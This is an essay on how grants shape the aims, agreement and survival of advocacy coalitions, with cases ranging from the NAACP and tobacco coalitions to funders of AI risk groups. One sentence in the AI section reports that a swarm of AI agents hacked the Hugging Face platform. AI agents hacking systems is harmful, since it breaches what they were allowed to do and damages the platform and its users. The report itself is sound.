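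The design is impressive in scale, but it can't rule out selection. ExxonMobil had good reason to fund organisations whose writing it already liked or whose writing was moving in that direction. Following the texts over twenty years helps address this for groups whose output changed suddenly after a first payment, but it helps less for groups that were changing anyway. What the organisations published also might not match what their staff believed, as with the clearance companies in Pechmann and Hinkel's German case.

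Funders may also encourage agreement in how they describe a project. Paul Ylvisaker, who directed much of the Ford Foundation's grantmaking in the 1960s, advised its staff to "search for consensus in approach and resolution", according to HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020). He introduced the foundation's Gray Areas Project, an urban development programme, while residents were protesting against slum clearance and demanding control of their neighbourhoods. He described the project in terms meant to suit both the protesters' organisations and his board. When a description is written to suit different groups, their support for it is weak evidence that they agree with each other.

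### Changing which aims a group pursues

The longest debate about whether funders change what their grantees do concerns the American civil rights movement. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert asked whether outside money had started the movement, as some of their colleagues believed, and whether it had later made the movement more moderate. They combined newspaper records of protests with data on grants. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, they found that protest came before the money. They also found that funders favoured moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and gave less once disruptive protest had declined.

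Jenkins and Eckert concluded that funding had "channeled" organisations in a more moderate direction. But some grants went to groups the funders knew to be militant, apparently to support them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its more radical "Black Power" agenda.

The main difficulty with the word "channeled" is that a movement can become more moderate without any organisation changing. Suppose a moderate group and a militant group each have a budget of $100,000, and a foundation gives the moderate group another $200,000. The moderate group's share of the movement's money rises from half to three quarters, although neither group has changed its beliefs or activities. Records of protests and grants can show that kind of shift, but not whether anyone inside an organisation gave up an aim.

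Megan Ming Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) examines a single organisation, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), in much more detail. In its early years the NAACP campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. It later became famous for its lawsuits against segregated schools, which led to the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Francis argues that a funder caused this change through "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to influence what a civil rights organisation decides to do.

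The funder was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation that started work in 1922 with money Charles Garland had inherited. It was most interested in labour and education. According to Francis, the NAACP had no foundation grants and no donor of $1,000 or more before the fund came along, so it was in the position that resource dependency theory describes.

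Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often the board discussed racial violence, labour, education and voting. Racial violence received the most attention every year up to 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply. She then compared the NAACP's papers with the Fund's to find out what had happened.

In 1924, James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the Fund's board, recommended further support for the campaign against lynching as his first priority and help for Black schools as his fifth and last. In May 1929, the Fund stopped accepting applications and decided to design its own projects. That October, a committee that included Johnson proposed a civil rights programme costing about $300,000. Its smallest item was $10,000 for work on lynching. The final plan of 1930 offered the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits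 over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, and nothing for lynching. The board approved the plan by six votes to five.

Francis also quotes letters in which Walter White of the NAACP asked the Fund's treasurer what he actually wanted. White eventually sent a draft that broadly followed the treasurer's suggestions, adding, "I have no pride of authorship." In her reading, White's delays and complaints were a quiet form of resistance.

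The legal historian John Fabian Witt is her main critic. In *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022), Witt points out that W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, led the Fund towards Black education when he applied for money to study unequal schools in the South. NAACP leaders argued that better schools would improve the position of Black workers, and the Fund was looking for something else after years of supporting strikes and unions with little success. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020) describes a published exchange with Francis in which Witt went further, arguing that the NAACP's leaders had turned the Fund's money towards an agenda they already had.

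Francis replies that Du Bois promoted many causes, was losing influence in the NAACP and complained when the 1930 grant left out his magazine. She accepts that organisations adapt to get money, but thinks calling this a free strategic choice ignores how much power a white foundation had over a poor Black organisation.

Both of them have to infer people's convictions from letters about money. White's irritation may have been resistance, but some of it came from having to supply cost estimates he thought he had already sent. Witt's evidence may show changed statements rather than changed beliefs, because the NAACP's leaders made their arguments about Black workers to a board that cared a great deal about labour. The board minutes are better evidence, but they measure attention rather than belief, since a board with a large grant for school lawsuits will spend more time discussing schools.

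The case is fairly good evidence that a grant can change which of its aims an organisation pursues, but poor evidence that a grant can change what people believe, and Francis doesn't say that it did. She notes that the NAACP remained interested in racial violence and tried again to get an anti-lynching law through Congress, but had committed most of its resources to the schools campaign.

The campaign's later history is more encouraging for a funder. The stock market crash reduced the Fund's assets, and Witt calculates that only about $30,000 of the promised $100,000 arrived. The NAACP and its lawyers nevertheless continued the schools campaign for more than twenty years. If Francis is right about how it began, an aim promoted by a funder long outlasted the funder's money. Doing the work may have convinced the lawyers, but they also won cases and built expertise, which would have given them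 reasons to continue even if it hadn't.

A shift in aims doesn't always lead to success on this scale. The Forge, a publication for political organisers, describes how Cesar Chavez, who led a movement of American farmworkers, began to seek foundation money because he feared that more moderate groups with grants would weaken the movement's agenda. His agreements with the Ford and Field foundations ruled out putting pressure on the large farming companies and shifted the movement from organising workers to providing educational services for their families. It is hard to argue that he had stopped believing in such pressure, since he had sought the money to protect the movement's agenda.

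Funders can also arrange for groups to contribute to a common programme while they continue to disagree. In *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007), the sociologist Tim Bartley used grant records and interviews to study how American foundations supported forest certification, a system of labels for wood from well-managed forests. Bartley argued that besides rewarding moderate groups, the foundations coordinated their grants to build a new field of organisations. Some groups developed the standards, while more confrontational ones, which did not have to become enthusiastic about markets, helped certification succeed by putting pressure on retailers to sell certified wood.

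Bartley's account rests on one case, in which the funders largely got what they wanted. Some environmental groups had been interested in certification before the large grants arrived, and we can't know how much of the field would have developed without those grants. But the case suggests that a funder may not need its grantees to agree, as long as it keeps paying for a programme in which their different activities fit together.

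### Why a single survey can't separate them

Selection is a problem for nearly all this research, because a funder that chooses grantees who already agree with it will share beliefs with them whether or not its money had any effect.

In a hypothetical city, the health foundation funds ten of the 100 community groups. In a survey, all ten say they support bicycle lanes, compared with 30 of the other 90. At least three histories could lead to this result. The table shows how many funded groups say they support the lanes at each stage, assuming that sincere beliefs outlast the grant.

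| What the grant did | Before the grant | During the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation selected supporters | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Joint work convinced the groups | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The groups changed only their statements | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A survey during the grant gives the same answer in all three cases. The gap between funded and unfunded groups is 100 − 33 = 67 percentage points. In general, this gap has two parts:

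observed gap = effect of the grant on the funded groups + gap that would exist without the grant

If the foundation selected supporters, the grant had no effect and the whole 67-point gap would have existed anyway. If joint work convinced the groups, the effect is 100 points and the gap without the grant would have been −33 points, because the ten groups began with less support for the lanes than the rest. We can't tell from the survey alone which is right.

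Asking the same groups several times helps, but it isn't enough. If a lorry kills a child on the shopping street during the grant, many groups may change their minds, whoever funds them. The effect of shared funding can also be mistaken for persuasion. Kammerer and Ingold's model accounts for each actor's type of organisation and how influential others think it is, but not for who pays it. If one donor paid two organisations both to meet and to support a carbon levy, their growing agreement could appear in the model as an effect of working together.

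To get better data, a researcher would have to ask every likely applicant about its beliefs, in confidence, before the foundation announces its grants. The researcher would then put the same questions to successful and unsuccessful applicants during the grant and again a year or two after it ended. Comparing their private answers with their published statements would help identify groups that had changed only their language. Records of how staff spent their time would show whether a group had changed its aims but not its beliefs.

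The comparison would be much stronger if the foundation used a lottery to choose among equally good applicants, since the winners and losers should then have similar beliefs at the start. To separate contact from money, it could give every winner a grant but require only half of them to attend joint meetings. If the groups that met came to agree more than those that only received money, and still agreed after the payments stopped, joint work would be the likely reason. Foundations that score applications instead of using a lottery could compare groups just above and just below the cut-off.

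The Garland Fund cut its grant to the NAACP because share prices had collapsed, not because the NAACP's beliefs had changed, so the cut is a little like an experiment. In 1933, White protested that the smaller budget meant abandoning issues the NAACP cared about. A year later, the NAACP's new lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided to spend the remaining $10,000 on education alone, because it was too little for a national campaign on two issues. But he was still spending the Fund's money, within limits the Fund had helped to set. To learn what the NAACP's leaders would have chosen for themselves, we would need to know how they spent money that came without conditions.

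## What happens to coalitions when their funding ends

When a grant ends, each member has to decide whether the coalition is still worth its time. Those that stay then have to decide who will pay for what the grant covered, and this decision can also break up the coalition.

### Five members and a secretariat

The following example, which isn't part of the Advocacy Coalition Framework, illustrates how this can happen. Five organisations, A to E, belong to a coalition, and a foundation pays each a yearly grant. The value column shows what each member thinks its participation is worth for the sake of the shared goal, which was *p* × *L* in the earlier inequality. All figures are in thousands of dollars a year.

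| Member | Value of the shared goal | Grant | Cost of coordinating | Surplus with the grant | Surplus without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| E | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | −4 |

While the grants continue, all five members gain by taking part, so they all stay. Someone who looked only at attendance couldn't tell B from D. When the grants stop, D and E would lose by staying, so they leave.

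Now suppose the foundation had also paid for a secretariat, which costs 9 a year and which the coalition needs for close joint work. A, B and C have surpluses of 6, 4 and 1, or 11 in total, so together they can afford it. But if they divide the bill equally, each has to pay 3, which is more than C's surplus, so C leaves. A and B then owe 4.5 each, which is more than B's surplus, so B leaves too. A can't pay 9 alone, and the secretariat closes.

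The members could have avoided this by paying in proportion to their surpluses. Each would then give up 9/11 of its surplus, so A would pay about 4.9, B 3.3 and C 0.8, and all three would still gain slightly by staying. This is the fair-shares condition that Schlager took from Ostrom. The three members care enough to keep the secretariat open, but whether they succeed depends on how they divide its cost.

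The example assumes that members report their surpluses honestly, although A has a reason not to. If A claimed a value of 7 instead of 10, the three surpluses would seem to add up to only 8, and the members might conclude that they couldn't afford the secretariat. The example also assumes that nobody's beliefs change and that the coalition is worth as much to A, B and C after D and E leave. It includes only monetary costs, whereas ORS Impact's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025) also counts compromise and loss of independence among the costs of joining a coalition. Finally, A, B and C could close the secretariat and keep phoning each other, which in the example would still be worthwhile for all three.

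### A network that ran on union money

The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network brought trade unions and environmental groups together for ten years. The unions provided support staff and means of communication, so the money came from some of the members rather than a foundation. Van Dyke and Amos report that the sociologist Brian Obach, in a 1999 article, considered the unions' resources pivotal to the network's survival. He attributed its collapse to the decline of those resources, ideological differences and communication failures.

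In the worked example, this would be like A paying for the secretariat alone for ten years and then running short of money. But Obach's three causes are hard to separate. A coalition communicates largely through its staff, so losing staff may well have caused some of the communication failures. Unions and environmental groups probably had ideological differences from the beginning. If so, those differences don't explain why the network collapsed when it did, unless the staff had been helping members settle them.

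The members had also come to support each other's issues, including some on which they had never taken a stand. Working together had produced some of the agreement a funder might hope for, but the network still collapsed. This counts against the idea that a coalition will support itself once its members have learned to agree, though it is only one case.

A disagreement can also end an alliance between unions and environmentalists even when funding hasn't run out. According to The Nation's *Actually, the Labor-Green Alliance Has Never Been Stronger*, the construction union LIUNA left the BlueGreen Alliance, a national coalition of unions and environmental groups, in 2012 because the coalition opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which LIUNA supported. The alliance continued without it. The Wisconsin network faced disagreements and a shortage of money at the same time, so we can't say whether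 it would have survived either one alone.

### Prevention coalitions after their grants

The best counts of coalitions that outlast their funding come from public health. In many American towns, schools, police, health services and volunteers form coalitions to prevent teenage drug use and delinquency. Communities That Care is a system for running such coalitions. Local people identify the main risks in their town and choose prevention programmes backed by good evidence.

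Unlike typical advocacy coalitions, these mostly run programmes instead of campaigning for policies. They also have no real opponents, since hardly anyone favours teenage drug use, so the devil shift can't do much to hold them together. But researchers counted them carefully after their grants ended, which is rare for political coalitions.

Feinberg, Bontempo and Greenberg (2008), in *Predictors and Level of Sustainability of Community Prevention Coalitions*, followed 110 Communities That Care sites in Pennsylvania that had each started with a three-year grant. Ninety percent continued after the grant ended, and between 3 and 8 percent closed in each later year. About two thirds were still operating four years after the grant.

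About one in ten of these coalitions closed as soon as the grant ended, and the others declined slowly. If only money had held them together, most should have closed immediately unless they had found a new source. But many sites had found new funding that equalled or exceeded the original grant, so their members never had to decide whether to continue without money.

Feinberg and colleagues also found that coalitions lasted longer if their boards worked well, according to board members or outside advisers, and if they had planned how to keep going. Well-run boards also attracted more money, but this explained only part of their advantage. Something besides funding therefore seems to have helped these coalitions survive. It may have been good management more than shared belief, because board members can agree about prevention and still run the board badly.

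People may also rate a board poorly because they can see that its coalition is failing. An earlier study of 20 Pennsylvania sites helps address this problem because it compared conditions during the first three years with what happened later. In *Sustainability of Community Coalitions* (2005), Gomez, Greenberg and Feinberg found that later sustainability was predicted by good internal functioning in the early years, members' knowledge of prevention, and how closely they followed the Communities That Care model. Knowledge of prevention is the closest any of this research comes to measuring beliefs about policy, although two people can know the same facts about drug use and disagree about what their town should do.

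A trial in seven states produced a similar survival rate. Researchers matched 24 towns in pairs and randomly chose one in each pair to receive Communities That Care. Support for the chosen towns ended in 2008, during a recession. *Sustainability of the Communities That Care prevention system by coalitions* (Gloppen, Arthur and colleagues, 2012) found that 11 of the 12 coalitions still existed 20 months later. Two thirds reported having a paid staff member. The surviving coalitions also followed the model's steps more closely than prevention coalitions in the comparison towns.

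But some of the work had declined. *Exploring the Sustainability of Community-Based Interventions* (2012), by the same researchers, reports that significantly fewer coalitions had paid staff than in 2007 and that a smaller proportion had a written action plan. The random choice of which towns received support doesn't help explain survival either, because all 12 coalitions then lost that support together, leaving no similar group that kept it to compare them with.

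Coalitions in another federal programme survived at about the same rate. Of 27 that had put evidence-based prevention programmes into practice, 19 were still active five and a half years after the grant ended, according to Community Psychology's *Sustaining Evidence-Based Prevention Interventions and Community Coalitions*. Prevention programmes lasted longer where the coalition's funding and expertise had grown and where it had written bylaws and membership lists. These predictors may not apply to the survival of coalitions themselves, since a coalition can drop a programme without closing. The count also excludes any coalitions that failed before running a programme.

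### Diabetes coalitions in the Pacific

A smaller project on diabetes, which is unusually common in Hawaii and the US-associated Pacific islands, let researchers look more closely at individual members. From 1999 to 2003, a centre in Honolulu trained coalitions in 11 communities with money from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The centre's funding ended in 2004. *Sustainability of the Pacific Diabetes Today Coalitions* (Aitaoto, Tsark and Braun, 2009) reports that nine of the 11 coalitions were still active in 2008.

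All nine had a supportive host organisation and a "champion", a respected local leader who kept the work going. The two inactive coalitions, in American Samoa and Yap, said they had stopped mainly because they lost their champion. American Samoa's champion died in 2003, before the funding ended, and Yap's died in 2007, three years after. The end of the grant may therefore not have stopped either coalition.

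One of the survivors, the Chuuk Women's Council, was much like the parents' association that a foundation pays to join the street coalition, in that it apparently took up a new cause at an outsider's suggestion. The council had existed since 1980 to help women become more self-sufficient, and health wasn't its focus. The Honolulu trainers approached it because it already had members on dozens of islands. Six years after the training, it was still running diabetes screenings and visiting patients, and it had also started educating people about tuberculosis and cancer.

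But the council's members already knew that diabetes was a serious local problem, so the trainers didn't have to persuade them. One of the council's two champions had the disease, and the other had relatives with it. The council also continued to receive outside help, including from a second CDC programme that the same Honolulu organisation had started in 2005.

All nine active coalitions took part in that second programme, and neither of the two inactive ones did. Aitaoto and colleagues conclude that continued technical assistance is critical to survival. The causation could easily run the other way, because a coalition that has lost its leader may not join a new programme. Aitaoto had also been the lead trainer in both programmes and carried out the interviews in person, so people may have been reluctant to say that the help had not been very useful.

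At least one coalition raised a substantial amount of money itself. The group on the Hawaiian island of Kauai started a Valentine's Day ball that brought in about $10,000 a year. This income didn't depend on any foundation's priorities. It wouldn't pay for many staff, but it could buy supplies such as blood sugar tests for people without insurance.

### How quickly the coalitions disappeared

The four counts cover different lengths of time, so it helps to convert them into an average yearly loss. If a share *s* of the coalitions survives after *t* years, the average loss per year is

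1 − *s*^(1/*t*)

For the 27 coalitions in the federal programme, *s* is 19/27 and *t* is 5.5, which gives a loss of about 6 percent a year.

| Coalitions | Time since the grant ended | Still active | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Feinberg and colleagues | 4 years | About two thirds | 10% |
| Seven-state trial, Gloppen and colleagues | 20 months | 11 of 12 | 5% |
| Federal prevention programme, Community Psychology | 5.5 years | 19 of 27 | 6% |
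| Pacific diabetes coalitions, Aitaoto and colleagues | About 4 years | 9 of 11 | 5% |

If losses continued at these rates, about 35 to 60 percent of the coalitions would still be active ten years after their grants ended. This projection is rough, particularly for the two smallest groups, where one more closure would change the result considerably. Still, it suggests that a coalition can often remain active after its first grant ends for longer than the grant lasted.

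But losing one grant doesn't mean losing all funding, because a coalition can apply for others. Minnick, Curran and Rigg (2026), in *Reframing Substance Misuse Prevention*, estimate that the American government spends about $665 million a year on a prevention system built mainly around local coalitions. They argue that coalitions depend on such outside money to keep going, and they would prefer to build prevention into schools and other existing institutions. These survival rates may therefore reflect how much money was available as much as how committed the members were.

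### Tobacco coalitions after a change of president

The SmokeLess States programme is a closer match for political advocacy. Through it, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health foundation, funded statewide coalitions against smoking from 1993 to 2004. Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft history prepared for another grant-maker, describes grants to 48 statewide coalitions and two others. Its totals for the programme's cost range from $88 million to $104 million.

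From 2000, the coalitions had to concentrate on changing policy, mainly through higher cigarette taxes, indoor smoking bans and insurance coverage for people trying to quit. The foundation could not pay for lobbying, so it required them to find matching money from other sources. Established charities such as the American Cancer Society and the American Lung Association often housed the coalitions.

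In 2003, the foundation's new president, Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, decided to wind down its tobacco work and concentrate on obesity. The case is unusually useful because the money ended for a reason unrelated to the coalition members' beliefs. The coalitions also had a rich and determined opponent in the tobacco industry, so if shared beliefs hold coalitions together, they should have stayed together.

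According to the draft history, the coalitions "tended to fade away once the funds dried up". This claim apparently relies on a retrospective that the foundation itself had commissioned. The draft doesn't say how many coalitions survived, give any dates, or explain what fading away meant, so the remark is much weaker evidence than the counts of prevention coalitions.

The members probably still cared about smoking. The American Cancer Society and others had campaigned against it for decades before the foundation took an interest. They may have closed the joint offices but continued to exchange information, as A, B and C could in the worked example. If so, the close coordination depended on the grant, but a looser coalition based on shared beliefs outlasted the grant.

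Success may also have weakened the coalitions. By the time the programme ended, 35 of the states had raised their cigarette taxes and seven had banned smoking in all workplaces, including restaurants and bars. Members in those states had less reason to stay than members in states where much remained to be done. A state-by-state comparison could show whether coalitions that had achieved their goals faded faster than those that had not. If they faded equally fast, the loss of funding would be the more likely explanation.

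The foundation also continued to fund tobacco policy work after SmokeLess States ended in June 2004. That month it started Tobacco Policy Change, which supported organisations in 33 states until the end of 2010 (Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, 2012). The programme was meant to build new coalitions that included groups tobacco policy had been slow to reach, such as tribal nations and people on low incomes. Some members of the old coalitions may have moved to the new ones, in which case a coalition could disappear while many of the same people continued to work together with new funding.

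The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) treats the smoking policy results as a joint achievement because the foundation's own evaluators could not divide the credit among the funders and advocates. The same difficulty arises in explaining why coalitions survive. A coalition with several donors may lose its largest one and continue for reasons that nobody can trace to a particular payment.

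The tobacco coalitions seem to have faded even though they had the kind of frightening opponent that is supposed to keep allies together, while most of the prevention coalitions survived without one. The resource view explains this more easily, since the prevention coalitions could apply for other federal grants. But the difference deserves little weight, because the evidence on the prevention coalitions comes from careful counts and the evidence on the tobacco coalitions comes from a single remark.

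### Does any case separate belief from money?

None of these cases shows that shared beliefs kept a coalition together. To show that, a researcher would need to know what the members believed before the money ended and whether they found more money afterwards. None of the researchers measured members' policy core beliefs, and most of the coalitions whose finances we know something about found other support.

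The trial of Communities That Care comes closest. If two thirds of the coalitions had paid staff after 20 months, three or four of the 11 survivors were continuing without any. Commitment alone may have kept them going, or they may have had an office in a school or health department whose employees did the work as part of their jobs, as happened in parts of the Pacific. The available figures don't show which.

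Money and commitment are also hard to separate because each can increase the other. In Pennsylvania, well-run boards attracted more funding. ORS Impact describes a similar process in Kübler's research on Swiss drug policy, where resources flowing into a policy area helped its coalitions persist. Some of those resources, such as new government jobs, can come from a coalition's own success. A coalition that lasts twenty years on public money may have won that money because its members were committed.

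The end of funding can also start a coalition. ORS Impact cites research by Okeke and colleagues on Nigeria, where deaths among mothers and children rose after the government stopped paying for a maternal health programme. People alarmed by the rise formed new coalitions. The money had paid for health care, not coordination, so the cut raised *L*, what people stood to lose, without taking away any member's grant.

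Two larger withdrawals could provide a better test. The MacArthur Foundation, long a major private funder of nuclear weapons policy work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. In 2025, the American government cancelled most programmes at its foreign aid agency, USAID. Each decision affected many organisations at about the same time, so researchers can compare coalitions that lost much of their income with others that lost little.

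The two would test slightly different things. A foundation that gives notice leaves its grantees time to look for other donors, while a sudden cut does not, as groups working on AI risk learned when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The aid cuts also took grants away from members of civil society coalitions but may have given them a new reason to campaign together, as in Nigeria. A study that recorded only which coalitions survived could not separate these opposing effects. Researchers would need to ask members what they feared losing and which other donors they had found.

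### What consultants advise funders to do

Most of the advice available to funders who want their coalitions to last concerns how coalitions form and succeed. In 2025 the Public Welfare Foundation, a grant-maker that supports work on criminal justice, commissioned two literature scans from ORS Impact. The foundation wanted to know how to support coalitions well, and the scans address that question more directly than what coalitions would do without a grant-maker.

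The scan on success for the Public Welfare Foundation recommends that coalitions choose funding that fits their mission, so that they don't drift from it and their members don't compete with one another. It also cites advice to seek varied sources of income, prepare new leaders before the old ones leave, and make the coalition's goals part of each member organisation's mission. Coalitions seem to work better when the community has some control over the resources.

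Several of these recommendations fit the evidence on survival. The deaths of the two champions in the Pacific show why preparing new leaders is worthwhile. Making the goal part of each member's mission would lead members to value it more, so fewer of them would resemble D and E. Most of the surviving prevention coalitions also seem to have found varied income. However, the scan's ten conditions for success don't include a plan for the funder's departure, even though planning ahead was one of the better predictors of survival in Pennsylvania.

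The scans are useful summaries, but a funder should probably read the original studies before relying on a particular finding. ORS Impact used ChatGPT and other AI tools to find articles and a program called Genei to summarise them, and its staff then reviewed the summaries. The scan on success draws on 36 articles. One passage in the scan on formation places Kübler's research in Sweden, although the title in its reference list refers to Swiss drug policy. The mistake doesn't affect the argument.

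It is also unclear how early a funder should tell its grantees that the money will end. The Honolulu centre discussed the end of its funding at every advisory council meeting, and the members agreed to spend the money on training instead of on activities that would need more of it later. Most of those coalitions survived. But *Community mobilisation approaches to preventing adolescent multiple risk behaviour*, a review of how such projects work in different settings, describes a Communities That Care pilot whose members lost motivation before the funding stopped, because they knew that no money would follow and saw little point in work that couldn't continue.

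The difference may be due to what members expected to remain after the funding ended. The Pacific coalitions had been free to design their own activities, and many had a host organisation that could continue them. The people in the pilot could see that their work would stop. An early warning is therefore probably most useful if the funder also helps members prepare for its departure. In the worked example, the foundation could use its last year of funding to help A, B and C agree on how to divide the cost of the secretariat before any of them leaves.

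## Who funds AI risk alliances and what their members believe

Groups that work on the risks of AI lost one of their largest donors within days in 2022. They may soon have far more money than the tobacco coalitions had. Much of their funding comes from a few foundations and wealthy people, several of whom hold large stakes in AI companies. The groups have found allies among trade unions, parents and evangelical Christians, who came to the subject for quite different reasons.

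### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest funder of AI risk alliances. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organization has given away about $7 billion and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. These totals include global health and animal welfare, so they don't show how much goes to AI risk.

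In November 2025, for example, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group. OpenAI later brought Redwood in to help analyse how a swarm of AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence, makes grants and runs its own campaigns. The largest known gift it has received was cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, worth roughly $665 million on paper in 2021. A news list published with the institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* includes the March 2026 launch of a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation.

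Other donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. The OpenAI Foundation is a newer donor and potentially a much larger one. Berger says the foundation's interests overlap with Coefficient's, including on what the foundation calls AI resilience.

Grassroots groups receive very little by comparison. Da Rui and Fournes report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI, which organises protests and letter-writing for a halt to advanced AI development, has run on less than $600,000 since 2023. Redwood's single grant was about 60 times as large, so the money is concentrated among recipients as well as donors.

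### Giving that depends on share prices

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund.

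Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and nobody knows how much the new donors will spend on AI risk instead of causes such as malaria or animal welfare. In the most widely quoted forecast, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the donors spent 10 percent of that a year, they would spend $37 billion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

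The forecast depends on what the shares are worth. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

 

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent, though the commenter would have guessed higher. After such a fall, the Anthropic founders' $112 billion would be worth about $22 billion.

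Chen also suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth invested in AI. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, although AsiaOne reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Consultants advise coalitions to find several sources of income, but this helps much less if the donors all hold AI shares, because the same crash would hurt all of them.

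### The collapse of FTX

Some of these groups have already seen a donor's wealth disappear. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million to AI risk and other causes by that autumn. When FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of its promised grants.

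Some recipients also had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would try to recover money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement, later agreed to pay back nearly $27 million. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and many early donors to AI risk work came from their movement. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) described the movement as still recovering from FTX almost four years later.

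The money ended for a reason unrelated to the recipients' beliefs, as it had for the tobacco coalitions. But Open Philanthropy and other donors soon invited the affected groups to apply for replacement funding, so a group's survival doesn't show that it could manage without grants. The new funding probably also made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

The timing is also a problem, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. AI risk soon attracted far more public attention, which gave many people a new reason to stay involved just as the grants disappeared. Many of the fund's grantees were individuals or research groups, so we couldn't learn much about coalitions from their survival. A grantee's departure wouldn't show weak commitment either, because, as *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* points out, people already working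 on AI safety may have to stop for lack of funding.

### The alliances

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is among the broadest formal alliances, with more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its members range from AI Safety Asia to the Atlantic Council, an American foreign policy institute. Tomicah Tillemann and Lara Galinsky run the coalition, which they co-founded with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact. Those three organisations sit on its steering committee with the Omidyar Network and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

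The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". It plans to coordinate policy work, help countries other than the United States and China develop a common strategy, and test messages that move people to act. It also wants to design its own kind of AI systems and create demand for them. The coalition doesn't name any donors or give a budget in its description of itself. Some of its steering organisations make grants, so they may well pay for part of the work, but that is a guess. So we can't say whether the coalition is belief-based or grant-dependent.

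A looser group formed around the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which participants discussed in New Orleans in January 2026. Its 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, helped coordinate the project, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

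The supporters listed with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) are a very mixed group. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, PauseAI and the Institute for Family Studies. Among the individuals are Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The list also includes a travel website and a sports photography business. But signing takes almost no effort and signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so a shared signature is at most weak coordination.

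The Future of Life Institute has also joined an alliance that others lead. In 2026, 40 organisations wrote to Congress asking it to protect workers in federal AI legislation (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. It may have done so out of real concern about jobs, or as the sort of favour that allies do for each other.

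Money for elections comes from a partly different set of people. According to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 American midterms by mid-October, supporting candidates in both parties. Guardrails Alliance, backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. Other groups include Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million in spending, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

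Donors told Curi that they were motivated less by party or particular policies than by fear that industry money would silence candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, decided to give after seeing what the industry's committee was doing. Some of these donors might therefore lose interest if the industry stopped spending.

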